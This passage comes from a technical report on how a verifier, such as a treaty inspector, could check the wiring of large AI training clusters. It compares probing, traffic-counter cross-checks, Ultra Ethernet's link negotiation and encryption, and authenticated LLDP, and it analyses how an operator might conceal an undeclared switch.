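OpenAI's probing program, Clustermapper, runs an agent on every server. Each agent sends probes to all the leaves its server connects to and to some of the spines. Every probe returns to the agent that sent it, so testing a link doesn't depend on another server being up. Together, the agents probe every link in the network once a millisecond.

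In the eight-plane design, a server with four NICs has 32 ports, each connected to a different leaf. Each leaf connects to as many NIC ports as it has uplinks, so if the servers divide the uplinks equally, each port has one uplink to test. Each server then sends only about 64 probes per millisecond, half to leaves and half to spines.

Comparing the two kinds of probe locates a fault. If a leaf probe returns and a spine probe through the same leaf does not, the link between the NIC and the leaf must be working, so the problem is further up. In the six-switch example, the pattern of lost probes would point to these faults:

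| Probes that fail | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Leaf and spine probes from one NIC on L3 | The link between that NIC and L3 |
| Leaf and spine probes from all four NICs on L3 | L3 |
| Spine probes from L3 to S1 only | The link between L3 and S1 |
| Spine probes to S1 from all four leaves | S1 |

Araujo and colleagues write that the result "gives ground truth about forwarding-plane health", unlike reports from the switches. One of their incidents supports this. During a training job on 75,000 GPUs, a spine switch stopped forwarding packets but stayed up. Clustermapper recorded the losses, and automated software rebooted the switch, which was forwarding normally again two minutes later. About a quarter of the job's connections lost packets, some 580,000 in all, according to figures Christoph Paasch of OpenAI presented in July 2026. Throughput dipped when the switch failed but had largely recovered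 before the reboot, because the NICs had moved their traffic to other paths.

LLDP would probably have missed this fault. A switch's processor produces its LLDP messages and can keep doing so after the forwarding hardware has failed, so the neighbour tables would still have listed all the spine's links. For a verifier, those tables would have been right about which links existed, because the cables were still there, so a failed probe is evidence of a fault but only weak evidence that a link doesn't exist.

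The job ran on the cluster that Araujo and colleagues call Cluster A, which mixes NVIDIA Spectrum-4 and Broadcom Tomahawk 5 switches. The vendors' controllers differ in which switches they can read, but Clustermapper doesn't need to log in to any switch. It only needs the switches to forward SRv6 packets. Its agents can also help join the planes, because each agent tests all the ports on its own server. The results could show that 32 ports on 32 leaves belong to one server with four NICs, which switch data alone does not show.

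### What probes add to the six-switch map

If every server has an agent, the probes cover all 24 declared links. They would also detect the two swapped cables at S1. S1's fixed table sends packets for L3 out of port 3, which now leads to L4, and L4 would normally discard them because they carry another switch's identifier. Spine probes from L3 and L4 to S1 would all fail, while probes to S2 would succeed. The LLDP neighbour tables explain the failures by showing where each cable actually goes.

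In a fabric with dynamic routing, this swap does little harm, and engineers can change the plan to match the cables. In this fabric, the swapped links stay out of use until someone moves the cables or rewrites S1's table, so the operator has more reason to keep the cabling as planned.

A forged link is harder to detect with probes. Suppose the operator has connected port 2 of L3 to X instead of S2 and forged the LLDP messages, so that the neighbour tables still show the old link. To return L3's spine probes, X also needs S2's identifier (0600) and a table entry for L3. An administrator can configure both on any switch that supports SRv6. The probes would then come back on time, and Clustermapper would report a healthy link.

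Training traffic would not get through, however. Packets from L3's servers to L1 through S2 would reach X, which has no connection to L1, and MRC would record the path as bad. A server on L3 could expose the deception directly by sending a longer probe to 5f00:0:0300:0600:0100:0500:0300::, a loop through S2, L1 and S1 that X could not complete. Clustermapper's standard probes don't make such loops, since they go up to one switch and back.

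The operator could defeat the loop by connecting X to S2 and having X forward the traffic. Every probe would then return, though the detour might add a measurable delay to a path that normally takes a few microseconds. The operator would also need equipment that could forward at the full speed of the link, which is much harder to arrange than sending a false name every 30 seconds.

A returned probe also doesn't show that each identifier belongs to a separate machine. For one small test cluster, Araujo and colleagues divided Tomahawk 5 switches into virtual switches to imitate a fabric with four racks and four spines, and SRv6 packets crossed it as they would have crossed a real one. An operator could use the same feature to make a few switches look like many, or to put a declared leaf and an undeclared one in the same physical switch.

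These probes cannot reach the original cable to X, in port 7 of L3. Filsfils and colleagues describe an orchestrator that discovers the topology when the operator first sets up the fabric, then passes the topology to the NICs. If that topology leaves out X, no agent has an address for X, so no probe goes there.

The frequent probes also might not reveal someone moving a declared cable. Unplugging it for ten seconds would lose about 10,000 probes in a row, but Cluster A had several brief link failures between leaves and spines in a typical minute. OpenAI leaves such links in service and gives their repair a low priority. A verifier would have to pick out the rewiring from thousands of ordinary interruptions a day.

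### Google's experience with wrong maps

Google has studied what happens when a controller acts on a wrong map. In the wide-area network that connects its data centers, a central controller chooses routes based on the topology and the demand, which is the amount of traffic to be sent from each site to every other. *The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google, Berkeley and the Technion, examined every major outage of a large cloud provider's network over five years. Incorrect inputs caused more than a third of the outages, more than any other cause.

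In one of these outages, a software update made regional programs send their parts of the map before all the routers had replied. (Routers do the same job here as switches in an AI fabric.) The combined map was missing about a third of the network's available capacity, but it passed the controller's checks that neither the whole map nor any region was empty. The omission was accidental, but a verifier who received that map would have had no more warning than the controller that it was incomplete.

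The 2024 paper proposed a method called Hodor for catching such errors. Its authors then built and tested a working system, which Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *CrossCheck*, describe. Both rely on the fact that data leaving one device has to arrive at another. For a link from L3 to S1, two relations should hold, apart from small differences in timing and lost packets:

bytes sent by L3 to S1 ≈ bytes received by S1 from L3

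total bytes received by S1 ≈ total bytes sent by S1

The first relation detects a wrong counter and the second helps to correct it. Suppose L3 reports sending 60 Gb/s to S1, but S1 reports receiving only 5 Gb/s from L3. S1 also receives 50, 40 and 30 Gb/s from the other three leaves, and it sends out 180 Gb/s in total. If x is the true rate from L3, then

x + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180

so x is 60, and S1's counter for that port is wrong.

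CrossCheck uses more evidence, with up to five estimates of the traffic on each link: the counter at each end, the balance of traffic at each of the two routers, and a prediction from the demand and the routers' forwarding tables. It groups estimates that agree to within 5 percent and picks the group with the most weight. It settles the most certain link first, then uses that value to estimate the others.

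CrossCheck decides whether a link is up by taking a majority vote of five signals. Two are the physical state of the port at each end, such as whether it detects light. Two more are the results, as seen from each end, of short "heartbeat" messages that the routers exchange. The fifth is whether the corrected traffic estimate is above zero. CrossCheck then compares the result with the controller's map.

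### The four-week trial and the simulations

Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck for four weeks alongside Google's live network, without letting it affect the controller. It raised no false alarms and caught the one known input error during that time, a bug that doubled every demand figure in a copy of the database. Google's staff took most of three days to find that bug by hand.

The trial provides more evidence about demand than about maps, since no topology error occurred during it. The evidence on topology comes from past incidents. In one, a service caused an outage by wrongly taking all the healthy links at a router out of use. When Krentsel and colleagues replayed the data, CrossCheck found that the links were up. It also detected every other topology error in their log of outages.

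In simulations, CrossCheck raised no false alarms about correct demand figures even when up to 30 percent of the counters were set to zero. The limit was about 25 percent when the faults affected all the counters on a router at once. CrossCheck also detected every simulated error that removed 5 percent or more of the total demand.

The simulation most relevant to a verifier used GÉANT, a European research network with 22 routers. Faulty routers reported all their links as down and all their counters as zero, although the links were working. Even with more than a quarter of the routers faulty, CrossCheck corrected about two-thirds of the wrong link states. But the false reports were not adjusted to match what neighbouring routers reported. An operator who wanted to deceive a verifier could choose false values that agreed at both ends of every link and balanced at every switch.

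### What counters add to the six-switch map

Counters would catch an error that comparing LLDP entries misses, such as the SONiC bug that leaves L3 and S2 listing each other after a technician removes the cable between them. Both ports have lost light, the heartbeats have stopped and no traffic is flowing, so all five of CrossCheck's signals would show the link as down.

They are less useful for finding X. CrossCheck starts from a fixed list of links, and if the cable to X isn't on the list, CrossCheck never votes on it. X's traffic could then be noticed only if it upset the balance between what L3's declared ports take in and what they send out. If X sends 50 Gb/s to L3's servers and receives 50 Gb/s from them, the two totals stay equal. Accelerators that train together often exchange data in roughly equal amounts, so the imbalance could be close to zero.

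One-way traffic, such as copying a model to X, would leave an imbalance, but it might be too small to notice. In Google's network, the totals at 95 percent of routers balanced to within 0.21 percent. A fully loaded switch in the MRC design takes in 51.2 Tb/s, and 0.21 percent of that is about 108 Gb/s, slightly more than one of its ports can carry. Averaging over a longer time would help with timing differences, but it would not remove the effect of MRC's packet trimming, in which a congested switch forwards only a packet's header and so sends fewer bytes than it received.

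The demand figures could reveal X's traffic even when it is balanced, because L3's servers would be receiving data that no declared server had sent. But CrossCheck treats a mismatch on a few links as a measurement fault and reports wrong demand only when mismatches are widespread. In the trial network, it raised an alarm if fewer than 71.4 percent of links matched. In the 131,072-GPU design, a switch that exchanged data only with the servers on one leaf would cause mismatches on a few hundred of the 2.1 million links. A verifier would therefore want the raw counters, before CrossCheck corrected them.

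The raw counters could also help detect a cable that the operator unplugs before an inspection. CrossCheck reads running totals of bytes sent and received on each port. If port 7 of L3 is supposed to be empty but its total is several terabytes, something was connected to it earlier. The operator could clear the total by restarting the switch, so the verifier should also ask when each switch last restarted and compare that with earlier readings.

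Even correct counters on every port would not show which accelerators work together. Suppose servers on L1 and L2 each send 100 Gb/s through S1, and servers on L3 and L4 each receive 100 Gb/s. The counters are the same whether L1 sends to L3 and L2 to L4, or L1 sends to L4 and L2 to L3. Krentsel and colleagues use a similar example to explain why CrossCheck cannot infer demand from counters alone.

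### From a wide-area network to an AI fabric

Nobody has published a test of CrossCheck on an AI fabric, and the Hodor paper lists data center networks as an open question. The basic relations between counters hold in any network, and NVIDIA's engineers already look for uneven traffic in Spectrum-X fabrics, as Khashab and colleagues describe. But AI traffic comes in short bursts, so readings from two counters taken at slightly different moments may differ by more than they would on Google's network. Links can also be idle between jobs, which removes the traffic signal from the vote, although probes like Clustermapper's would keep every counter rising.

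Correcting the counters also becomes slow on large networks. It took about nine seconds on Google's trial network, which had roughly a hundred routers and a thousand links, counting each direction separately. The method settles one link at a time and recalculates the others after each one, so the work grows at least with the square of the number of links. On that basis, correcting the counters on a fabric with 2.1 million links would take months or years. Krentsel and colleagues expect that better code could speed this up. An operator could also check each plane separately, or skip the correction and use only the four status signals.

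For a verifier who receives the results from the operator, the two systems compare as follows:

| Property | Clustermapper | CrossCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic origin | None: no signature described on probes or results | None: no signature described on counters or verdicts |
| True links | Good against faults; a forged link needs a device that returns or forwards packets | Good against faults; poor if the operator falsifies both ends |
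| Completeness | Poor: agents test only the links in their topology | Poor: starts from a fixed list of links |
| Freshness | Very good if the operator is honest: every link each millisecond | Good if the operator is honest: counters every 10 seconds |
| Independence | None: the operator runs the agents and the switches | None: separate from the controller, but under the same operator |

Krentsel and colleagues call their signals independent because they come from different parts of a router, so one bug is unlikely to affect every signal, but an administrator can still falsify all of them.

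### Probes from an inspector's own server

Unlike reading counters, probing would let an inspector test the network without relying on the operator's records. An inspector with a server on L3 could test all eight leaf–spine links with three loops, each going up through one spine, down to another leaf and back through the other spine. Testing one plane of the 131,072-GPU design would take about 65,000 loops, or a little over a minute at one per millisecond. The inspector would need a port in each plane but wouldn't need any passwords.

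The inspector could also search for undeclared switches. There are only 65,536 possible 16-bit identifiers, so a server on L3 could try each one as the second stop in a probe and see which probes came back. This would find X if L3's table had an entry for it and X returned the probe. An operator could hide X by reaching it through an ordinary address or by blocking the inspector's probes. Filsfils and colleagues recommend that operators restrict which programs can send SRv6 traffic and which paths that traffic can take, because a compromised server could send data along unintended routes. An inspector would need an exemption from those rules and would have to trust that the operator had granted it.

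Probes can also reach the NICs. Sohan and colleagues explain that a NIC answers MRC's own path probes by swapping the sender's and receiver's addresses, without needing an open connection. The inspector could count the replies, but one computer could answer for a thousand addresses, and an undeclared NIC could stay silent.

Even when a probe loops back to the inspector's server, the inspector can't prove which route it took, because each switch erases its identifier as it forwards the packet and adds nothing in its place. The operator could program L3 to send the probes straight back, and they would look the same as probes that had visited S1. With a second server on another leaf, the inspector could confirm that some path connects the two and measure how much data it carries. That would help against an operator who exaggerated a cluster's connections, but an operator who wanted two halves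 of a cluster to look separate could block traffic between the inspector's servers.

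## Ultra Ethernet: LLDP negotiation and encrypted transport

An inspector can't prove which route a probe took because the switches add nothing to it. Ultra Ethernet, an open set of protocols for AI and high-performance computing networks, might help because it uses LLDP to set up links and can encrypt and authenticate the traffic between NICs.

AMD, Broadcom, HPE, Intel and Microsoft began work on Ultra Ethernet in early 2022, according to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025). According to BTW Media, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium launched in July 2023, and its founders also included Arista, Cisco, Eviden and Meta. The consortium operates under the Linux Foundation. It published version 1.0 of its specification in June 2025 and the current version, 1.0.3, on 16 July 2026. The specification is 573 pages long and covers everything from server software to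 the signals on the cable. Rip Sohan of AMD and Eric Spada of Broadcom helped write both this specification and the one for MRC, the transport that OpenAI uses.

Most of what Ultra Ethernet adds to switches is optional, and a compliant network can use ordinary Ethernet switches.

### How two ports agree on optional features

Two of the optional features need cooperation from both ends of a cable. Link-layer retry (LLR) resends a packet over the link that corrupted it, which is faster than having the original sender resend it. Credit-based flow control (CBFC) stops a port from sending more data than the port at the other end has room to store. Opsasnick's *Overview of UEC Link Layer Retry (LLR) and Credit-Based Flow Control (CBFC)* explains that CBFC, unlike LLR, prevents losses from full buffers.

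The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.1* (2025) defines two organisation-specific LLDP fields, one for each feature. Both fields start with the consortium's identifier, FA-7A-CB, and are sent to the "nearest bridge" address, which keeps an LLDP message on one link. Neither the *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026) nor the *Ultra Ethernet Specification 1.0.3 Release Notes* (2026) lists any change to these fields.

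The LLR field has a "wanted" value, LLR-W, and an "enabled" flag, LLR-E. On the link between L3 and S1 in the six-switch example, the negotiation works like this:

1. L3 and S1 each send LLR-W = 3, which requests retry in both directions.
2. When L3 has received S1's request, it sets its own LLR-E to 1 and sends an updated message. S1 does the same.
3. Each switch waits for the other's LLR-E = 1 before it starts using LLR.

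CBFC takes more steps because the ports also have to agree on quantities. It divides a link's traffic into as many as 32 virtual channels and sets up each direction separately. For traffic from L3 to S1:

1. S1 announces how its buffer is divided, how many credits it can offer and which channels it wants to protect.
2. L3 pauses those channels, resets its counters and chooses a credit size that suits S1's buffer. It then sends a "ready to send" flag for each channel.
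3. S1 finishes its own setup and replies with "ready to receive" flags.
4. L3 starts sending on those channels, using credits.

If the two ends don't match, the results are mild:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The LLR field is missing at either end | LLR stays off |
| One port sends an LLR-W of 0, or a reserved value (1 or 2) | The other port turns LLR off |
| The CBFC field is missing at either end | CBFC stays off |
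| The sender can't support the receiver's buffer unit, a channel or a credit limit | The sender returns an error code |
| The two ends assign packets to channels differently | The sender can return an error code; if nobody corrects the mismatch, the credit counts go wrong and the link can lose packets |

None of these outcomes takes down the link. A device that doesn't support Ultra Ethernet can still connect and exchange ordinary traffic. This helps compatibility, but it also means that an undeclared switch doesn't have to negotiate anything.

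### Authentication of the negotiation messages

The consortium expects operators to use the LLDP data to "map the network topology" and to find paths that support the optional features. But the chapter on link negotiation defines no signature, key or other way to check who sent a message, so a port accepts a neighbour's name and flags without verifying either.

The chapter's security advice concerns its YANG data models. It makes implementers and administrators responsible for limiting access, much as the IEEE's drafters did in 2004, so it does not protect a verifier from the operator.

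The data models let management software set a port's own LLR-W, but only read LLR-E and the values received from the neighbour. An operator therefore can't alter the received values through this interface, though modified switch software could still report false ones.

### What a completed negotiation adds to the map

With plain LLDP, L3 can announce itself to S1 without having received anything from S1. An LLR-E of 1 from L3 means L3 has also received S1's request, if L3's software reports the flag truthfully. A controller that reads only S1 could therefore use the flag as evidence that messages pass in both directions.

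Once LLR is running, the two ports also exchange acknowledgements as 8-byte control messages below the level of Ethernet frames. A device that copies only frames from one port to another would not pass them on. This makes it harder to fake the link between L3 and S2 by connecting X to L3 and a small computer to S2. If LLR is active on S2's port, the computer needs hardware that supports LLR.

X is a real switch and may already support LLR, so the operator would have less trouble at that end. The acknowledgements don't identify the device that sends them. The operator could also leave LLR off on both ports, although this might look odd if every other link in the fabric used it. Forging the negotiation messages takes no special skill, since Xena Networks documents test equipment that sends them.

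The buffer values in the CBFC field could serve as a rough fingerprint of the receiving chip, because they depend on its design. If a port that identifies itself as S2's advertises a different buffer unit from S2's other ports, a verifier has a reason to trace the cable. But X could copy S2's values, and two switches of the same model would normally have the same ones.

The operator can still turn off LLDP on X to hide the original cable, which connects X to port 7 of L3. Negotiation then fails and the link works as ordinary Ethernet. The specification also allows the operator to configure LLR or CBFC manually on that link, without negotiation, so hiding the cable from LLDP doesn't have to reduce performance.

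### Encryption between endpoints

Ultra Ethernet's other relevant feature is an optional security layer in its transport protocol, which carries data between servers. The layer protects packets all the way from one endpoint to another. An endpoint is normally part of a NIC and has its own network address. The consortium assumes that an attacker may control the switches, so the endpoints hold all the keys. In hop-by-hop encryption, by contrast, the devices at the two ends of each cable share a key.

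heise online's *Ultra Ethernet is ready* describes encryption as standard on every connection. The specification lists it as required for shared clouds but optional for dedicated AI training clusters, which are the clusters a treaty inspector would probably care about most. Endpoints must also support encrypted and unencrypted services at the same time, so finding some encrypted traffic doesn't show that all of it is encrypted.

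Endpoints that need to communicate belong to a secure domain and share a secret key. A separate program, the secure domain management entity, admits and removes members, assigns their identifiers and distributes keys. The specification does not define how this program communicates with the endpoints. It also puts attestation and authentication of each endpoint out of scope, so an implementer has to decide how to verify that a new member is a genuine NIC.

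The sender encrypts each packet with AES-GCM, a standard cipher, using a 256-bit key. It also adds a 16-byte code calculated from the packet and the key. The receiver recalculates the code and drops the packet if the codes differ.

There are three ways to get the packet key from the domain's group key, K. In direct mode, every member uses K itself. In cluster mode, each sender i has its own key:

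K_i = KDF(K, epoch, rekey, i)

The KDF is a one-way function that produces new keys from an existing one. The epoch is a number that the management program controls. "Rekey" is an optional part of the packet counter that makes the key change automatically. In client-server mode, the server holds K and gives each client only a key derived for that client, so one client cannot read another's traffic.

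The specification limits each cipher key to between 2^27 and 2^34.5 packets, depending on the security assumptions, because a key becomes less secure with use. An 800 Gb/s NIC sending 4-kilobyte packets at full speed sends about 24 million a second, so it would reach the lower limit in less than 6 seconds and the upper one in about 17 minutes. A verifier who recorded traffic to check later would therefore need a record of many keys.

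Every packet also has a counter value that its sender must never reuse with the same key, but the security layer does not use this counter to reject repeated packets. The layers above it handle repeats by tracking sequence numbers in the two main reliable delivery modes. A third reliable mode, for operations that are safe to repeat, has no replay protection in the transport. Receivers can also reject packets from old epochs, but an epoch is only a number, so a verifier can't use it to tell when someone sent a recorded packet.

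### What a shared group key proves

Suppose all 16 NICs in the six-switch example belong to one domain in cluster mode. A NIC on L1 receives a valid packet with the identifier of a NIC on L3. To check it, the receiver uses the formula to calculate K_i from that identifier. All members hold K, so any other member can calculate the same K_i and use it to create a packet that passes the check.

So a valid packet shows that someone with the group key created it and that nobody without the key has changed the protected parts since. It doesn't prove which member sent it. As heise online puts it, each member of a group trusts all the others.

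The specification reduces this risk by requiring a trusted part of each endpoint to hold the keys and keep them from the server's software. If all the NICs meet this requirement, a program on one server can't simply take K and impersonate another NIC. But the verifier then relies on the hardware and on whoever runs the management program that handed out K, which in an ordinary cluster is the operator.

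The verifier also needs K or K_i to check the code, and either key would let it forge packets, as with SNMPv3's shared keys. Another government might therefore suspect the verifier of forging the packet. K would also let the verifier decrypt the domain's traffic, which an AI company is unlikely to accept. In cluster mode, the operator could limit the exposure by handing over only one sender's K_i for one short period.

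A valid packet also doesn't show which cables it crossed. The check gives the same result whether the packet went from L3 to L1 through S1, S2 or an undeclared switch, because the encryption is designed so that endpoints don't have to trust the network between them.

### Counting endpoints instead of cables

A domain's membership list could still help a verifier count accelerators. If the accelerators behind X take part in an encrypted training job, their NICs need the group key, and the management program would normally admit each NIC and assign it an identifier. The list could also help the verifier avoid counting a multi-port NIC several times, because an endpoint can use one address for its ports on separate planes. The verifier would still need to check the count against the hardware, since one server can have several endpoints.

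An operator who wanted to hide those accelerators could edit the list, copy the key to them without recording it, or run the job unencrypted. The list would therefore be most useful to a regulator who trusted the operator and wanted a second figure to compare with the cabling.

An inspector could get stronger evidence by acting as the server in client-server mode. The inspector would create the group key, give each NIC its own derived key, and send each one a random number to return. A correct reply from NIC 9 would have to come from someone who held NIC 9's key, which no other NIC would need. The random number would also show that the reply wasn't replayed from an earlier exchange. But the operator could load all 16 keys into one computer and have it answer for all 16 NICs. To rule that out, the inspector would need proof that each key was locked inside a separate, genuine NIC, and Ultra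 Ethernet doesn't define such a proof.

| Property | Link negotiation | Encrypted transport with a group key |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic origin | None: no signature on the messages | Partial: a key holder can tell that some key holder sent the packet |
| True links | Good against accidents, poor against deception | None: a packet has no proof of its path |
| Completeness | Poor: a device can connect without negotiating | Poor: a membership list covers only endpoints in encrypted domains, and no switches |
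| Freshness | Partial, as with plain LLDP | Partial: most repeated packets fail at the receiver, but a recording has no reliable date |
| Independence | None: the operator administers both ends | None unless the verifier controls the keys |

### Prospects for signed discovery

Ultra Ethernet would be a convenient place to add signatures to LLDP. Its members make both switches and NICs, so one agreed format could cover every link in the fabric. The consortium notes that devices with LLDP can often support Ultra Ethernet's negotiation with only a software update. Ultra Ethernet's two existing LLDP fields use two of 32 possible subtypes, which leaves room for a signature field. An LLDP field can hold 511 bytes, and a common type of digital signature takes 64 bytes. Quantum-resistant signatures can take more than 2,000 bytes, but the 2022 amendment to LLDP allows for longer data.

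The consortium also plans to offer its work to other standards bodies, including the IEEE. In July 2025, IEEE 802.1 (2025), the group that maintains LLDP, invited Ultra Ethernet's experts to contribute to its projects. A signature format could therefore start in Ultra Ethernet and later become part of LLDP, although the invitation mentions retry, flow control and packet trimming but not authentication.

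The counterargument is that the main obstacle to signed discovery is keys, not space in the message. Every switch would need a private key, and there would have to be a way to establish which device holds it. Ultra Ethernet's security design puts keys only in the endpoints and treats switches as untrusted. That is sensible for protecting training data, since a compromised switch can't read it, but the switches hold the information about how the leaves and spines connect. The specification also has no format for a topology report, so even signed neighbour entries would reach a verifier in whatever form each controller used.

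Making the signatures optional, as the link features are, would also do little for completeness. The consortium could give operators a performance reason to sign by requiring a valid signature before a port turns on LLR or CBFC. But a hidden link could still run without those features, and the current rule on manual configuration would let an operator turn them on without a signature.

The specification does not assign topology evidence or device identity to any working group. The management group comes closest, since it is responsible for managing fabrics and endpoints, including the protocols and data models involved. Version 1.0.1 scheduled that group's contributions for a future release, and version 1.0.3 has no management chapter. A common format for topology reports would fit the group's remit, but the consortium would also have to decide how switches get their keys. The existing security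 chapter doesn't cover how even NICs get theirs.

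## Experiments with authenticated LLDP and the relay problem

Ultra Ethernet leaves LLDP unauthenticated, but since about 2015 researchers have tried to authenticate LLDP, mostly in software-defined networks. In such a network, a central controller decides how the switches forward packets, usually through a protocol called OpenFlow. The controller also writes the LLDP messages, which makes a cryptographic check easy to add but limits what the check can prove to an outsider.

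### How a central controller finds a link

Suppose a controller of this type runs the six-switch example. It finds the link from port 1 of L3 to port 3 of S1 like this:

1. The controller writes an LLDP message containing L3's identifier and port number 1. It sends the message to L3 with an instruction to transmit it from port 1.
2. L3 transmits the message, and S1 receives it on port 3.
3. S1 returns the message to the controller, along with its own identifier and the number of the port on which the message arrived.
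4. The controller takes one end of the link from the message and the other from S1's report, and records a link from L3 to S1. It then tests the opposite direction in the same way.

Chen, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization*, explain that software-defined networks have no standard discovery protocol, so many controllers reuse LLDP for convenience. The switches in these networks only pass LLDP messages along, whereas in ordinary LLDP each switch writes its own.

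The controller writes every message and checks it when it returns, so a secret key never has to leave the controller. Ordinary LLDP would need a key in every switch.

The method is worse than ordinary LLDP at finding undeclared equipment, though. If the controller sends a message out of port 7 of L3, X receives it but can't return it because X has no connection to the controller, so the controller records no link. With ordinary LLDP, the operator has to silence X to keep it off the map.

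### TopoGuard

In *Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks* (2015), Hong, Xu and colleagues examined eight controllers: Floodlight, OpenDaylight, OpenIRIS, Beacon, Maestro, NOX, POX and Ryu. In all eight, an attacker who had taken over a server could make the controller record links that did not exist. They demonstrated the attacks in Mininet, which emulates a network on one computer, and on a small testbed of PCs and home routers.

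Their defence, TopoGuard, adds two link checks to the Floodlight controller. One uses a keyed hash, a short code calculated from a message and a secret key. TopoGuard calculates the code from the switch identifier and port number, using the SHA-256 hash function, and puts it in an optional LLDP field. An attacker who changes either value can't calculate the matching code without the key.

The other check gives each port on a switch a role. A port that receives LLDP messages becomes a switch port, and one that receives a server's own traffic becomes a host port. TopoGuard raises an alarm if an LLDP message later arrives on a host port, or if a new server's traffic arrives on a switch port. This rule would need changing in an AI fabric, where servers and NICs often send LLDP messages.

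The keyed hash added little work:

| Task | Time added by the hash | Total time for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a port's first message | 0.431 ms | 0.536 ms |
| Creating later messages | 0.005 ms | 0.171 ms |
| Checking a returned message | 0.005 ms | 0.304 ms |

Later messages take little computation because TopoGuard calculates the code once for each port and then reuses it. But this reuse also means that a recorded message remains valid, so the code is not evidence of when the controller sent it.

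These timings allow a rough estimate of the processing load at a larger scale. The 131,072-GPU design of Araujo and colleagues has about a million leaf–spine links, so testing each one in both directions every 30 seconds takes about 70,000 messages a second. At TopoGuard's speeds, creating and checking these messages would occupy about 33 processors, with hashing using less than one of them. Most of the processing for central discovery at this scale would therefore be message handling rather than authentication.

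### Comparing hashes with signatures

At the University of Calabria, Spina, Tropea and De Rango (2023), in *Mitigation of LLDP Topological Poisoning Attack in SDN Environments Using Mininet Emulator*, compared a keyed hash with two types of digital signature. They ran Mininet and the POX controller in a single virtual machine. The controller authenticated the switch identifier, port number and time to live in each message, using one of these methods:

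- **HMAC**, a standard keyed hash, with SHA-256 and a 128-bit key that changed in every round of discovery.
- **RSA signatures** with a 2,048-bit key.
- **ECDSA signatures**, which use elliptic curves, with keys of 256, 283, 384 and 409 bits.

HMAC had the lowest overhead, adding little time per message and almost no processor use. RSA used the most bandwidth and processor time, mainly because generating its keys takes a lot of computation. RSA signatures were faster to check than ECDSA signatures, and ECDSA became slower as its keys grew longer. Spina and colleagues concluded that ECDSA gave the best security and that HMAC was a good choice where simplicity and speed mattered more.

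A scheme called LiFAMA also uses a keyed hash, but with a new key for every message. This stops an attacker from reusing old messages, which TopoGuard's fixed codes allow. LiFAMA's developers tested it with POX and Mininet on networks of 2 to 40 switches. It lengthened discovery by about 0.2 percent on small networks and about 12 percent on one with 1,020 links.

LiFAMA also checks each link against a database of approved links and rejects any not listed, even if the hash is valid. This keeps false links off the map, but it would also omit a real cable that the operator had never declared. A verifier should therefore ask for the rejected links as well as the map.

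These tests used emulated networks and, in TopoGuard's case, a few small devices. None of these studies tested authenticated LLDP on an AI fabric. Computing signatures is still unlikely to be an obstacle there, especially if each switch signs its own messages. A 512-port switch that sends one message per port every 30 seconds needs about 17 signatures a second, and an ordinary processor can produce thousands.

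Some controllers have since adopted these ideas. According to Chen and colleagues, Floodlight and OpenDaylight now include a hash in their messages and ONOS includes a changing secret, while Ryu and POX have no such protection. They also found that all five controllers, and the ten discovery protocols they studied, were still vulnerable to at least one way of fabricating links.

### Who can check the code

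A keyed hash protects the controller from other people's messages. For a message m and a secret key K, the controller calculates

code = HMAC(K, m)

and checks a returned message by repeating the calculation. Anyone else who wants to check the code also needs K, and could then forge codes too. As with Ultra Ethernet's group keys, a valid code therefore can't convince a third party.

A digital signature separates the two abilities, because creating it takes a private key and checking it takes only the matching public key:

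signature = Sign(private key, m)

Verify(public key, m, signature) = valid or invalid

The public key can't create signatures, so the operator can publish it. Two governments that distrust each other could then check the same signed record and get the same answer. They would first have to establish which switch the key belonged to, because an operator could publish a key that belonged to no switch.

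The Calabria experiment did not use this advantage, because the controller both signed and checked the messages, and a keyed hash is enough for that. The signatures would help a verifier only by proving that the controller, which the operator runs, had written the messages.

Research on software-defined networks usually assumes that the controller is honest. For example, Dhawan, Poddar and colleagues (2015) built SPHINX to detect attacks by switches that might lie about everything except their identity, but they trusted the controller and assumed that most of the switches were honest. A treaty inspector has to consider that one party may control all of them.

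The signature also covers only one end of the link. In the example, the signed message contains L3's identifier and port, but the controller learns the other end from S1's report. A signed record of the whole link would also need S1 to sign a confirmation that L3's message had arrived on port 3. The switches would need keys for this, which the discovery protocol L3DL provides for.

### What a valid signature leaves open

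Suppose L3 and S2 each sign their LLDP messages with their own key, so that X can no longer impersonate S2. If the operator connects X to both switches, X can still relay the signed messages between them unchanged. Each switch then receives a genuine, current message from the other and can sign an accurate record of it. The map shows a direct link between L3 and S2, although X and any accelerators behind it are between them.

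The relay problem is that a valid signature shows who wrote a message, but not how many devices it passed through on the way. Changing the key or adding a random number doesn't help, because a relay can forward a new message as easily as an old one. Azzouni, Boutaba and colleagues (2017), in *sOFTDP*, make the same point about keyed hashes, whether the key is fixed or changing.

Hong and colleagues acknowledged this limit in TopoGuard. TopoGuard's port roles can expose a relay that also sends ordinary server traffic, but the controller cannot distinguish a relay that sends nothing of its own from part of the cable. They suggested that detecting such a relay might require measuring the physical signal.

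Signatures still make the deception harder. The operator can no longer connect S2's port to a small computer that forges messages from L3, because the computer now needs a working connection to L3 to relay signed ones. The relay also takes more equipment than editing a name in a configuration file.

Wireless networks have the same problem, and Poturalski, Papadimitratos and Hubaux (2008) analysed it mathematically in *Secure Neighbor Discovery in Wireless Networks*. They considered two devices that could measure time perfectly but didn't know their own locations. If a relay could forward messages with less than a certain delay, no protocol based on timing alone could reliably tell the devices whether they were direct neighbours, but a secure protocol was possible if the relay was slower. If the devices knew their locations, a protocol could succeed even against a relay with almost no delay.

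Relays are easier to detect in a data center than in a wireless network, because the equipment stays in place and a verifier can measure the route a cable takes. The cable's expected length then serves much the same purpose as the known locations. Without that length, a verifier who measures a long delay can't tell a relay from a long cable.

### How much delay a relay adds

The usual defence against relays is distance bounding, which Brands and Chaum introduced in 1994. One device sends an unpredictable challenge, the other answers using a secret key, and the first measures how long the answer takes. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) gives the longest acceptable time as

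2 × (maximum distance ÷ signal speed) + processing time

Light takes about 5 ns to travel a metre of fibre. For a 20-metre cable, the first part of the formula is therefore 200 ns, with 100 ns in each direction.

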